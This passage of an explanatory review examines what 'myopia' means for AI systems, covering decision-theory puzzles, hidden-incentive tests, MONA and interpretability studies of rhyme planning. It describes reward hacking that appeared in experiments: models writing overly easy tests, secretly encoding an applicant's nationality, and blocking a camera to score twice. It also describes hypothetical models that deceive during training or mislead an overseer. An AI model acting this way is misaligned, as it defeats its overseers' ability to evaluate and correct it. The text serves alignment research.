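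Consequence-blindness can occur without value myopia, as in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict existing text. Later positions in a transformer can use the activations at earlier ones, so the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Training can therefore make the network compute information that helps predict a token many words away, perhaps making its prediction of the next token less accurate. But the training text is fixed, so the model's predictions can't change which tokens come next, and training doesn't reward it for choosing words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

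A commenter on the post distinguished these two effects using a small hypothetical network. It receives a number x and must output the x-th Fibonacci number followed by the next one. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, as in 34, 55, 89. A shared part, f, processes x and passes its result to two output parts, g₁, which produces the first answer, and g₂, which produces the second. During training, g₂ also receives the correct first answer.

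Suppose x is 10, so the answers are 55 and 89, and g₂ is too small to work out 89 without help. In principle, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, hiding the number 34 in the decimals for g₂ to add to 55. Training will not teach it to do this. The updates to g₁ depend only on the error in the first answer, which the extra decimals increase, and g₂ receives the correct 55 rather than g₁'s output. Training updates f using the errors in both answers, however, so if f has limited capacity, it may give up some accuracy on the first answer to improve the second.

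So g₁ has value myopia and f does not, although they belong to the same network and both are consequence-blind. Anyone who calls such a network myopic has to specify which part they mean. Saying that f "values" the second answer is also a stretch. With unlimited capacity, f could fully support both answers and would not have to trade one against the other. The trade therefore reflects how training divides limited computation, which is not obviously a preference. The size of this effect in real language models has to be measured.

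### The button

Even if "myopic" refers only to a system's goals, valuing only the present doesn't determine what the system will do. Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, show this with an agent that can press a button once per episode. Pressing earns +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Refraining stands in for deception because the agent gives up reward now to avoid a larger loss later, so a developer who wants a myopic agent should hope that it presses.

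The agent's reward in the current episode depends on what it does and on what its predecessor did in the episode before:

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | +1 | −9 |
| Agent refrains | 0 | −10 |

Pressing is better by 1 in the current episode, whatever the predecessor did. The −10 it causes falls in the next episode, which this agent's goal doesn't include, so the agent presses.

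But suppose the agent knows that its predecessor ran on the same weights and faced the same choice. It may reason that whatever it decides now, its predecessor probably decided too. It should then expect a total of −9 if it presses, because its predecessor probably pressed as well, and 0 if it refrains. Refraining now looks better, even though the agent still cares only about the current episode. This kind of reasoning is called superrationality.

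Refraining can have the higher expected reward even if the predecessor doesn't always make the same choice as the agent. If p is the probability that it does, the expected reward is 1 − 10p for pressing and −10(1 − p) for refraining, so refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55.

Someone who follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, will object that the agent cannot change its predecessor's past choice and so should take the extra 1. Two agents with the same short-sighted goal can therefore behave differently because they follow different decision theories.

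Uncertainty about the current time step can have a similar effect, even on an agent that considers only what it causes. In another version of the example, pressing gives −10 to every agent after time step 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which step it is in. If q is the probability that it is past step 1,000, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10q, so the agent should refrain if q is more than 10%. Similarly, a model that can't tell training from deployment might behave deceptively to get a better result in deployment, which it thinks may already have begun.

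Xu and Hubinger also apply this to two players, Alice and Bob, who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Alice would normally defect against a cooperative Bob, to get 2 instead of 1. But if there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their moves, defecting gives her an average of 0.5, less than the 1 she gets from cooperating. She then cooperates even though she is as selfish as before, because she doesn't know whether her move will count as hers or Bob's.

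The definition of a myopic agent therefore needs to restrict how the agent reasons as well as what it values. Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its copies in a prisoner's dilemma, never be unsure which agent it is or what time it is, and never change itself into an agent that reasons differently. Causal decision theory meets the first condition but not the last, because an agent that foresees many such dilemmas would do better by turning itself into one that cooperates. Another proposal, lonely causal decision theory, has the agent assume that its actions have no effect on any other decision, including its own later ones. One commenter thought that making an agent reason this way would be about as hard as giving it good goals, and pointed out that ruling out uncertainty isn't enough, because an agent could be certain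 that it was in a simulation.

### A short-sighted goal for any behaviour

Xu and Hubinger mention a more basic problem, which is that some myopic utility function fits any sequence of actions. The construction is the one that makes every deterministic system count as perfectly goal-directed, applied to one step at a time. If a system follows the rule π, so that after a history h it does π(h), the utility of doing a at that step is

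u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

If π describes a spy who spends twenty years winning people's trust and then betrays them, the spy counts as myopic, because each day they took the only action that earned a reward of 1 that day.

If we add up this utility over the spy's whole career, giving every day equal weight, the same behaviour maximises the total, so the spy also counts as perfectly far-sighted. Any behaviour fits a definition that lets the observer choose any utility function, and the same problem arises when dividing a network's output into subagents.

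Requiring the utility function to be simpler than the behaviour it explains would exclude many such cases, since a function that lists every move the spy makes is as long as the list of moves. But it would not exclude this one:

u(h, a) = the expected amount of money the agent will have in ten years if it does a now

This is short, and the agent maximises it separately at each step, yet the agent is an ordinary long-term planner. To exclude such an agent, we also have to forbid the utility from depending on anything that happens after the current step. Hubinger has suggested a similar restriction, that the objective should depend on the agent's output directly and not through its consequences.

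An agent whose only goal is not to press the button passes both restrictions, because its goal is simple and concerns only the present step. But it refrains every time, just as a deceptive agent would. The only way to exclude it is to fix the utility function before looking at the behaviour, for example by using the training reward. An observer can then test whether the button agent is "myopic with respect to this reward" by seeing whether it presses. If nobody knows what a network values, the observer has to infer a utility function from its behaviour in some situations and then test that function in others.

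Xu and Hubinger doubt that the strange cases will matter in practice. A model could have the myopic goal of doing well under gradient descent and so behave well in training for bad reasons, but they think this goal is more complicated than most reasonable training objectives and don't expect training to reach it. They may be right about which goals are likely, but that doesn't clarify what "myopic" means.

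### Copying a far-sighted reasoner

Hubinger has argued that a model could be both useful and myopic if it tried only to produce the output that a particular far-sighted person would produce. Such a model would write a ten-year business plan if asked, and it would reason about the distant future when the person would, but its own aim would be to match the person's answer in the present step.

Critics, some of them speaking for the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted that the far-sightedness could be confined in this way. They argued that a poor copy of a person would lack the reasoning that made the person's plans work, while a good copy would include whatever long-term scheming the person is capable of. Hubinger accepted that a model imitating a deceiver would deceive, and proposed choosing something safe to imitate. He said he cared about "myopic" in the sense that the imitator adds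 no deception of its own.

Much of this dispute is about which property "myopic" names. The imitator clearly lacks cognitive myopia, and its outputs can have effects years later, but it may still have value myopia. One way to test for this is to have the model advise a person and also predict what they will do each day. The model could give them an unusually simple plan today to make their actions easier to predict tomorrow. An imitator with value myopia would not do this if the simple plan is a worse match for the advice it is supposed to imitate today.

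Passing that test would not make the imitator safe. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes the simulator, which is the model that predicts text, from the characters it simulates. A simulator that doesn't seek power will still write the words of a character who does, and if somebody lets those words control a bank account, the effects are the same as if the simulator sought power itself. People also disagree about whether training a network to imitate a far-sighted person would leave it with long-term goals of its own, which is a factual question that definitions can't settle.

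### Letting one episode affect the next

Most training divides experience into separate episodes, and nothing done in one affects the reward in another. An agent that would give up reward in one episode to get more in a later one therefore never has the chance, and it behaves the same as an agent that wouldn't. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces tests in which actions in one episode do affect the reward in later ones.

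"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that are present and incentives that are revealed. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If training never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's readership, that incentive stays hidden.

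In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance, σ², from the error at the next step. If σ² is more than 0.25, this manipulation lowers the total error over time.

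Ordinary gradient descent doesn't learn to manipulate. At each step it moves the second prediction back towards zero, because that reduces the current error. It gives the earlier prediction no credit for making the next step easy. Demski describes the general problem as one of parasites. Any part of the network that can give the easy answer benefits from the manipulation, including parts that didn't incur the earlier error that made it possible, so the part that did incur it loses influence.

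Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 has an easier problem and a lower loss by the time the learners are compared, so its weights are copied to others. Many of the learners trained this way failed the test, even though the loss function was unchanged.

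A second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting earns a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward in the next round. Some agents learned to cooperate even with a discount factor of zero, when we would expect them to defect every time. This happened both under population-based training and under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

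Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from its own investments. This worked in both tests but not in a more realistic simulation of content recommendation. That failure is a concern because developers often have an outer loop without calling it one. A company that trains ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one that users keep returning to is selecting for effects that no single training step rewarded.

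These tests classify learning methods, but "myopic" is supposed to describe the finished network. A network with fixed weights needs a different version of the test, in which it has enough information to infer that its present output will affect a later episode. Even then, a network that passes up the later reward may have failed to infer that the reward was available. Krueger and colleagues kept their environments extremely simple to be confident that a learner would act on any incentive it had learned about.

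### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

More recent work uses myopic training for a narrower purpose and claims less for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, in which an agent earns a high reward through a plan that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the current reward plus the discounted sum of later ones:

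r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over the later steps j

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the sum with an overseer's opinion:

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to take actions with later benefits, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea. A chess student would learn in a similar way if a teacher gave marks for moves the teacher considered promising and none for winning.

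In one of the experiments, a language model is given programming problems and first writes tests that a correct solution should pass, then writes the solution. David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on AXRP that this imitates a situation in which the developer cannot independently check solutions and depends on the model for part of the evaluation. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For a program that identifies prime numbers, it might test only primes, so a program that always answers "yes" would pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but solved the problems much better.

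Similar differences appeared in two other settings. In one, a model could secretly encode a loan applicant's nationality in its notes and use it in its later decision. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera and then score twice, although its designers wanted it to score only once.

The overseer has to rate each action before seeing how it turns out. Otherwise the rating carries later results back into the current step, and the researchers found that multi-step reward hacking could then return even though the training was still formally myopic. So using only one step's reward in each update isn't enough to rule out this hacking, because that reward may already reflect later results.

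A theorem in the paper states that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The theorem follows from a diagram of which quantities affect the training objective, so it describes what that objective rewards. Farquhar and colleagues explain it by saying that the agent doesn't "care" about the returns from future actions. That is a stronger claim, because a network can acquire goals that its objective didn't reward. They acknowledge elsewhere that although MONA removes an incentive, a model whose developers have given it a character might still pursue multi-step hacks for its own reasons.

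MONA trains agents myopically, but the agents don't have, and aren't meant to have, cognitive myopia or consequence-blindness. An agent may need to think carefully about the future to propose actions that a far-sighted overseer will approve of. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer within the step, for instance by making a bad plan sound good.

The protection also depends on what counts as one step. In the paper, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. If a single step consists of writing and running a large program, the agent could carry out a whole scheme within it. Demski had a similar worry about a system with a one-second horizon. The method also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems and present it as preparation for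 more capable ones.

### Models that want their reward now

Some recent arguments about danger concern models that look short-sighted. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* sorts the motivations that training might favour into three families. Schemers want to influence what happens in deployment as a means to something else. Fitness-seekers want the influence itself, or something close to its causes, such as a high reward. The third family is mixtures of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. A model that wants only a high reward in the current episode seems to have value myopia, and it would be reassuring if it ignored offers from anyone who might gain power later.

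A model whose goal is "reward in the current episode" might still be influenced by what people could do after the episode, depending on what that phrase means. Suppose developers store a score for each episode, and somebody could change it a year later. A model whose goal is the score recorded at the end of training can ignore that person, but one whose goal is the score the episode finally receives has a reason to please them now. Both goals seem to concern only the current episode, and they produce identical behaviour as long as nobody might change the scores.

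One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks that current reinforcement learning methods push reward-seeking models towards short-sighted choices, at least if their training includes suitable dilemmas. For example, such a model should learn to defect against its copies, unless the developers also select among whole models, as in population-based training. The commenter mainly worries that a model might come to believe it is probably in a simulation run by someone who will reward it for different behaviour. Training may do little to discourage this belief, because during training the imagined simulator would usually want the same behaviour as the real developers. The commenter also suspects that long-term values would tend to prevail in a model that reasons for long enough.

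Developers could test for this directly by telling a model that a third party will later rescore the episode, then giving it a task on which the third party and the developers want different things. If this changes what the model does, the model seeks reward from someone other than its developers, even if it would still press Xu and Hubinger's button.

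## How has myopia been measured in language models?

Training can make a transformer's computation at one word help predict a much later word, as it did for the shared part of the Fibonacci network. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much this matters in real language models. They also gave what appears to be the first mathematical definition of a myopic language model. The definition is about how a network uses its computation, not about goals.

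### How later words train earlier computation

A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text. To follow what training does, imagine that each position has its own copy, θ₁ for the first, θ₂ for the second and so on. For a text with three predictions, the total loss is

L = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + ℓ₃(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃)

The second loss depends on θ₁ because the second position uses activations computed at the first. Gradient descent on L therefore adjusts θ₁ to improve all three predictions. In a text of 64 tokens, there are 64 terms for a position's effect on its own loss and 2,016 for a position's effect on the loss at a later position. The copies are really a single set of weights, so each update adds all these effects together.

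Wu and colleagues describe two ways in which a model's earlier activations could become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help predict the next token but will help predict a later one. Breadcrumbs are features the model computes because they help predict the next token, but which also turn out to help with later tokens. A probe that reads future words from a model's activations can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

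To separate them, the researchers trained some models without the terms for later losses. Each update treated the activations from earlier positions as constants, which is the stop gradient that Hubinger compared to myopia. The model can still use those activations, but an error on a later word no longer changes how it computes them. This is a form of myopic training, and any information in the resulting model's activations that helps predict later words should be breadcrumbs.

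### The myopia gap and the local bonus

In the definition, weights θ̃ are myopic if the choice θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

Every position before i uses θ̃, and only the weights at position i can vary. So a model is myopic if, given what it has computed for the earlier tokens, no other weights at position i would predict the next token better on average. Requiring only that the weights minimise the loss at each position would not rule out pre-caching, because a change to shared weights could improve the tenth prediction by altering what the first nine positions compute.

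The myopia gap is the cost of restricting a model to myopic weights:

gap = (lowest L with myopic weights) − (lowest L with any weights)

The local myopia bonus is calculated for one particular set of weights, θ*:

ĉ(θ*) = max over θ of Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ) ]

For a given architecture and dataset, the gap compares the best weights of two kinds, so it doesn't show whether any particular model is myopic. The local bonus measures how much better other weights could predict the next token from a particular model's activations for the earlier tokens. If the bonus is zero, that model is myopic in this sense.

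The gap and the local bonus can differ a lot. Suppose pre-caching makes a model's loss 0.50 higher on present words and 0.51 lower on later ones. The local bonus would then be around 0.50, but the gap would be only 0.01, even though the model uses much of its computation for later words. Wu and colleagues make a similar point in an appendix, where they split the gap into an improvement on the present word and a decline on later words.

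A positive bonus doesn't always indicate pre-caching, either. An untrained network has a huge bonus because almost any trained weights would predict better, but it does no pre-caching. The bonus is informative about pre-caching only if the model under study and the comparison model are about equally well trained.

### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache, the researchers invented a task in which pre-caching is the obvious strategy. At each step the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. The right answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten steps if it is on.

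The easy method is to calculate sin(10x) as each number arrives and store the result, although it is irrelevant to the answer at that step. A model that doesn't do this has to calculate ten sines at once when the switch comes on, which is hard for the small two-layer transformers in the experiment. The table shows the loss divided by p, to adjust for how rarely the switch is on. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

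| Training | Switch on 1% of the time | 10% | 30% | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The models with ordinary training solved the task, and the myopically trained ones did little better than answering zero. Linear probes found sin(10x) in the ordinary models' activations after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it from x, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary models learned to pre-cache even when p was 0.01, which gives a 90% chance that no later step will use a given sine.

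A second experiment used multiplication. The researchers padded the numbers with zeros, which gives a model extra positions where the next token is easy to predict and it could be working on the answer. A model with ordinary training could use these positions. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly about 99% of the time when each number was padded to ten digits. A model with myopic training got 39% of five-digit pairs right without padding and only 5% with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training did not reward the model for working on the answer during the zeros, and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

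### How much do language models prepare?

English text gave a very different result. The researchers trained several versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Version | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts the next token from a frozen ordinary model's past activations | 3.26 |
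| No access to past activations | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12, so the myopic version gave the correct token about 11% less probability, on a geometric average. Compared with the version without access to past activations, the loss is 2.05 lower with ordinary training and 1.93 lower with myopic training, so about 94% of the benefit remains when the model can't learn to pre-cache. Most of what GPT-2 uses from earlier words therefore seems to be breadcrumbs.

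Comparing the third version with the ordinary model gives the local bonus. The third version can use all its computation to predict the next token, because a separate model supplies the past activations, but its loss is only 0.02 lower. The ordinary model thus gives up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. The myopic version did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, when there was little earlier text to use, and worse later on.

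Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight models from the Pythia family, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, and found that the gap increased with size from 70 million weights upwards. However, they started from published models that had already gone through ordinary training, because their dataset was too small to train the largest ones from scratch. Some of the trend may therefore reflect how well models of different sizes adapt to a change of training method.

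These results apply to passages of 64 tokens and to training on existing text. The definition doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, in which a model's own outputs become part of the text it has to continue. The model could then also reduce later losses by choosing a sentence that is easier to finish, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from pre-caching.

### Planning a rhyme

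The myopia gap shows whether earlier computation helps a model predict later words, but not whether the model has chosen a particular word in advance. Researchers have mostly studied the second question with rhyming couplets, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word the model has already seen.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. They could also make the line end with "green", which doesn't rhyme, by inserting a direction for that word. In *What's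 the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the examples as persuasive but few, and point out that outsiders can't reproduce the work because the model is closed.

Haiku's computation was not myopic here, since it represented a word several tokens ahead. But like the model that predicts chess moves, Haiku could do this even if its only goal were to make its next prediction accurate, because representing a likely ending helps to predict the words before it.

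Later studies set stricter conditions for calling something a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word from a model's activations is not enough. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict what it will output much later, but the task needs no planning. They have two conditions:

- Forward planning: a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word.
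- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce words that lead up to it.

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop the model from naming the city. But the model would probably write "is" next even without that representation, so this is forward planning without backward planning. Maar and colleagues use these two terms in much the same way.

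Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in terms of individual sparse autoencoder features. The feature must promote a particular future token. Subtracting it early must also change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the future token, and remove the future token from the output. They call it improvisation when a feature promotes the future token but has an effect only immediately before that token appears.

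This definition of planning excludes the clearest cases of pre-caching. If the model stores a feature at the line break and doesn't use it until the rhyme is due, the feature has no effect on the next token, so it doesn't count as planning. A planned rhyme that influences the next word already helps the model predict that word, so myopic training could produce it, and evidence of planning in this sense is therefore not evidence of pre-caching.

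### Do the earlier words lead to the rhyme?

Backward planning is easiest to see in short phrases. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", the more common article. The model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its features for the upcoming noun made it less accurate on these cases, and multiplying the same features by five improved results on sentences that models had got wrong. These features worked partly through other features that promote the article, so the effect was more than a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

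Couplets were harder. The researchers took 985 first lines and, at the end of each, weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and checked whether the remaining words made the new rhyme more likely. They didn't. Models steered towards the new rhyme produced it about as often after the words of the original second line as after those of the new one.

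Tracing the circuit suggested why. Qwen-3 starts the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged activations over lines ending in one rhyme, such as "pain", and over lines ending in another, such as "sick". Adding the difference between these averages to the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. By itself this is weak evidence of planning, because making the activations at "sick" resemble those at "pain" is much like changing the word. A model that chose its rhyme only when it had to produce the rhyming word would still attend to the altered activations.

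Their better evidence comes from removing the first line. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what was left. If it still tends to choose a word in "-ick", the remaining words must make that ending more likely. All the models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, and when given lines written under steering, they favoured the new rhyme to a similar degree. Some of this effect could come from subject matter, because lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about similar things.

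Both studies included Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement is partly about standards. Maar and colleagues counted any increase over chance as evidence of backward planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen looked for new words that suited the new rhyme better than the old words did.

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both of their conditions, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, so they concluded that the model improvised. But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python programmers specify with a 1 near the end of the command. A feature that promotes "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed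 the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

The study recorded a result as "can't say" if the future token already appeared in the prompt or if steering made the output nonsensical. It also found that the model switched between planning and improvising within a single task, so it would be misleading to call the whole network's computation myopic or non-myopic based on one couplet.

### Reading a rhyme and using it

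Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that probes and interventions can give very different evidence. They call the representation at a position planning-compatible if a probe can read the coming rhyme much better there than at other positions. A causally active planning site must meet a stricter condition, which is that replacing the activations there with ones from a different rhyme redirects the model's output towards that rhyme.

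One study trained linear probes on 1,000 rhyming couplets to predict the final word, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest model studied from each of three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B), probes predicted that word much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the second line. The difference was also clear in every smaller Gemma-3 model, but not in the Qwen3 models up to 8 billion weights or the smaller Llama-3 models. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead, about the usual distance to the rhyme, did no better than guessing common words.

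They then tested whether the models used this information by activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one version and "fear" in the other. A successful patch at the line break of the "fright" version made the second line rhyme with "fear". They tested five such pairs, with 20 completions for each pair at each layer.

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the best layer produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The effect was close to zero in all the other models. Replacing the activations at every layer together gave the same picture:

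| Model | Probe reads the rhyme at the line break | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |

Qwen and Llama continue to rely on the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme. The line break contains the same information, perhaps only because it attends to that word, but the models hardly use the copy. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops doing so around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to have that effect. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Replacing what they carry produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect.

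The interval is wide because success rates varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs. Gemma also differed from the other two models under a second method, which added steering vectors and used far more data. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, so the difference between models doesn't depend on one set of prompts.

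It is less clear that Gemma's line break holds a plan. The rhyme sound comes from a word the model has already read, so the line break could simply store information about earlier text. Ma and Rui measured only whether the second line ended in the other rhyme, not whether the words before it prepared for that ending. They also acknowledge that patching might insert information that influences the output even if the model doesn't normally read that information from the line break.

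### Avoiding the first step towards a toxic answer

A simpler approach is to observe which of two options a model chooses. In the 2022 post *Steering Behaviour*, Murphy and Megan call a language model non-myopic if it can make a worse prediction of the next token to get a lower total loss over several tokens. They asked models to choose at random between two answers labelled A and B, one toxic and one helpful. They expected a myopic model to choose each label about half the time, because the labels are neutral. A non-myopic model might avoid the toxic answer's label because it would have to write that answer next.

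They used 1,088 such prompts, and 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were toxic or both were helpful. Three of the four InstructGPT models they tested, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, preferred the helpful answer's label. The original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, and the InstructGPT models also showed almost none on the control prompts.

The researchers later realised that a myopic model could behave in the same way. Both answers appear in the prompt, so a model could learn to avoid a label that appears next to abusive text, without taking into account what would follow the label. They concluded that the experiment could not distinguish myopic from non-myopic behaviour.

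The way OpenAI trained these models makes the myopic explanation more plausible. Murphy and Megan had expected non-myopia because they thought the models were trained by reinforcement learning on ratings of whole answers. They later learned that most of the models had been fine-tuned to imitate human-written answers and top-rated model answers. Toxic answers and their first tokens would be rare in that data, so a model that only predicted the next token would learn to avoid those first tokens.

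One commenter raised a more general objection by comparing three models. The first has a prompt stating that the AI never says anything offensive. The second has learned to imitate the first without the prompt. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for offensive conversations. All three should avoid the toxic answer's label, so the commenter thought that either all of them or none of them should count as myopic. Murphy replied that the first was consistent with myopia and that the third probably wasn't, because it had trained on whole completions. But this distinguishes the models by their training history alone, not by their behaviour.

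Other commenters disagreed about what "myopic" meant. One thought that GPT-3 was non-myopic because it prefers "a" when the next word will be "tiger". The authors replied that it predicts "tiger" in order to get "a" right, which is myopic by their definition. Another commenter said that beam search, which generates text by comparing several continuations before choosing one, would remove most short-sightedness within a sentence but would hardly affect whether a model was safe.

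Murphy and Megan planned a follow-up that would compare prompts where the label alone is a complete answer with prompts that imply the model must also repeat the text. They would count a stronger preference for the helpful answer in the second case as evidence of non-myopia. The comparison would help rule out the explanation based on nearby words, but it would not answer the commenter's objection. A model that predicts the text of an inoffensive speaker could show the same stronger preference when the prompt implies that the speaker will repeat the words.

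A footnote in their post describes a more promising test for models trained only on existing text. Suppose "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training data. An ordinary English word follows it 9,999 times, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". An accurate next-token predictor should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A model that favored easily predicted text might give it a much higher probability, because everything after the symbol is easy to predict. Its next-token prediction would then be measurably worse, and the error could not be attributed to anything in the prompt.

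Krueger and colleagues had each agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies this test to language models. Cooperation by a language model would be hard to interpret, because its training data contains many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma, and it may write what a cooperative character would do without seeking the later reward itself.

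### Why none of these tests measures values

The tests concern different senses of "myopic":

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Myopia gap | How much myopic training costs for a given architecture and dataset |
| Local myopia bonus | How much accuracy on the next token one set of weights gives up |
| Rhymes, articles and code | Whether the computation represents later words and uses them |
| Choice between labels | Whether behaviour avoids a token that leads to toxic text |
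| Game against its own past and future moves | Whether behaviour responds to its own later effects |

Value myopia concerns how a model trades off present results against later ones. To test for it, a researcher would have to offer the model a choice in which a worse result now brings a better one later, and then show that the later result was the reason for its choice. The rhyme studies don't involve this trade-off, because planning a rhyme can improve the next prediction as well as the final one. The choice between labels was meant to involve it, but a model could choose a label without considering anything beyond the label.

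The local bonus comes closest because it measures a sacrifice of present accuracy. But as with the Fibonacci network, the sacrifice may reflect how training divided limited computation rather than a preference.

A low bonus would not show that a model lacks long-term goals either. Suppose a model had such goals and, to get developers to release it, predicted every token as well as it could during training. No other weights would predict the next token better, so its local bonus would be zero and it would count as perfectly myopic.

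## Does a network have only one correct division into parts?

A whole network can be myopic, but a subagent or a shard would have to be part of a network. Anyone who claims to have found a subagent or a shard therefore assumes that the network divides into parts in a definite way. If many divisions fit the evidence equally well, the network may contain a cautious subagent under one division but not another. Theorem 11 raised this problem for a network's outputs, which are consistent with any number of divisions. Looking inside the network should rule out some of these, and researchers have begun to measure how many remain.

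### Matching a simple model to a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones, and matches each variable to a part of the network. The match is good if changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. A model of a network with a cautious subagent, for example, could have one variable for the subagent's recommendation and another for the recommendation from the rest of the network.

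Suppose a tiny network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. Unit 1 outputs 1 if at least one switch is on, and unit 2 outputs 1 if both are. The network subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5:

| Switches on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
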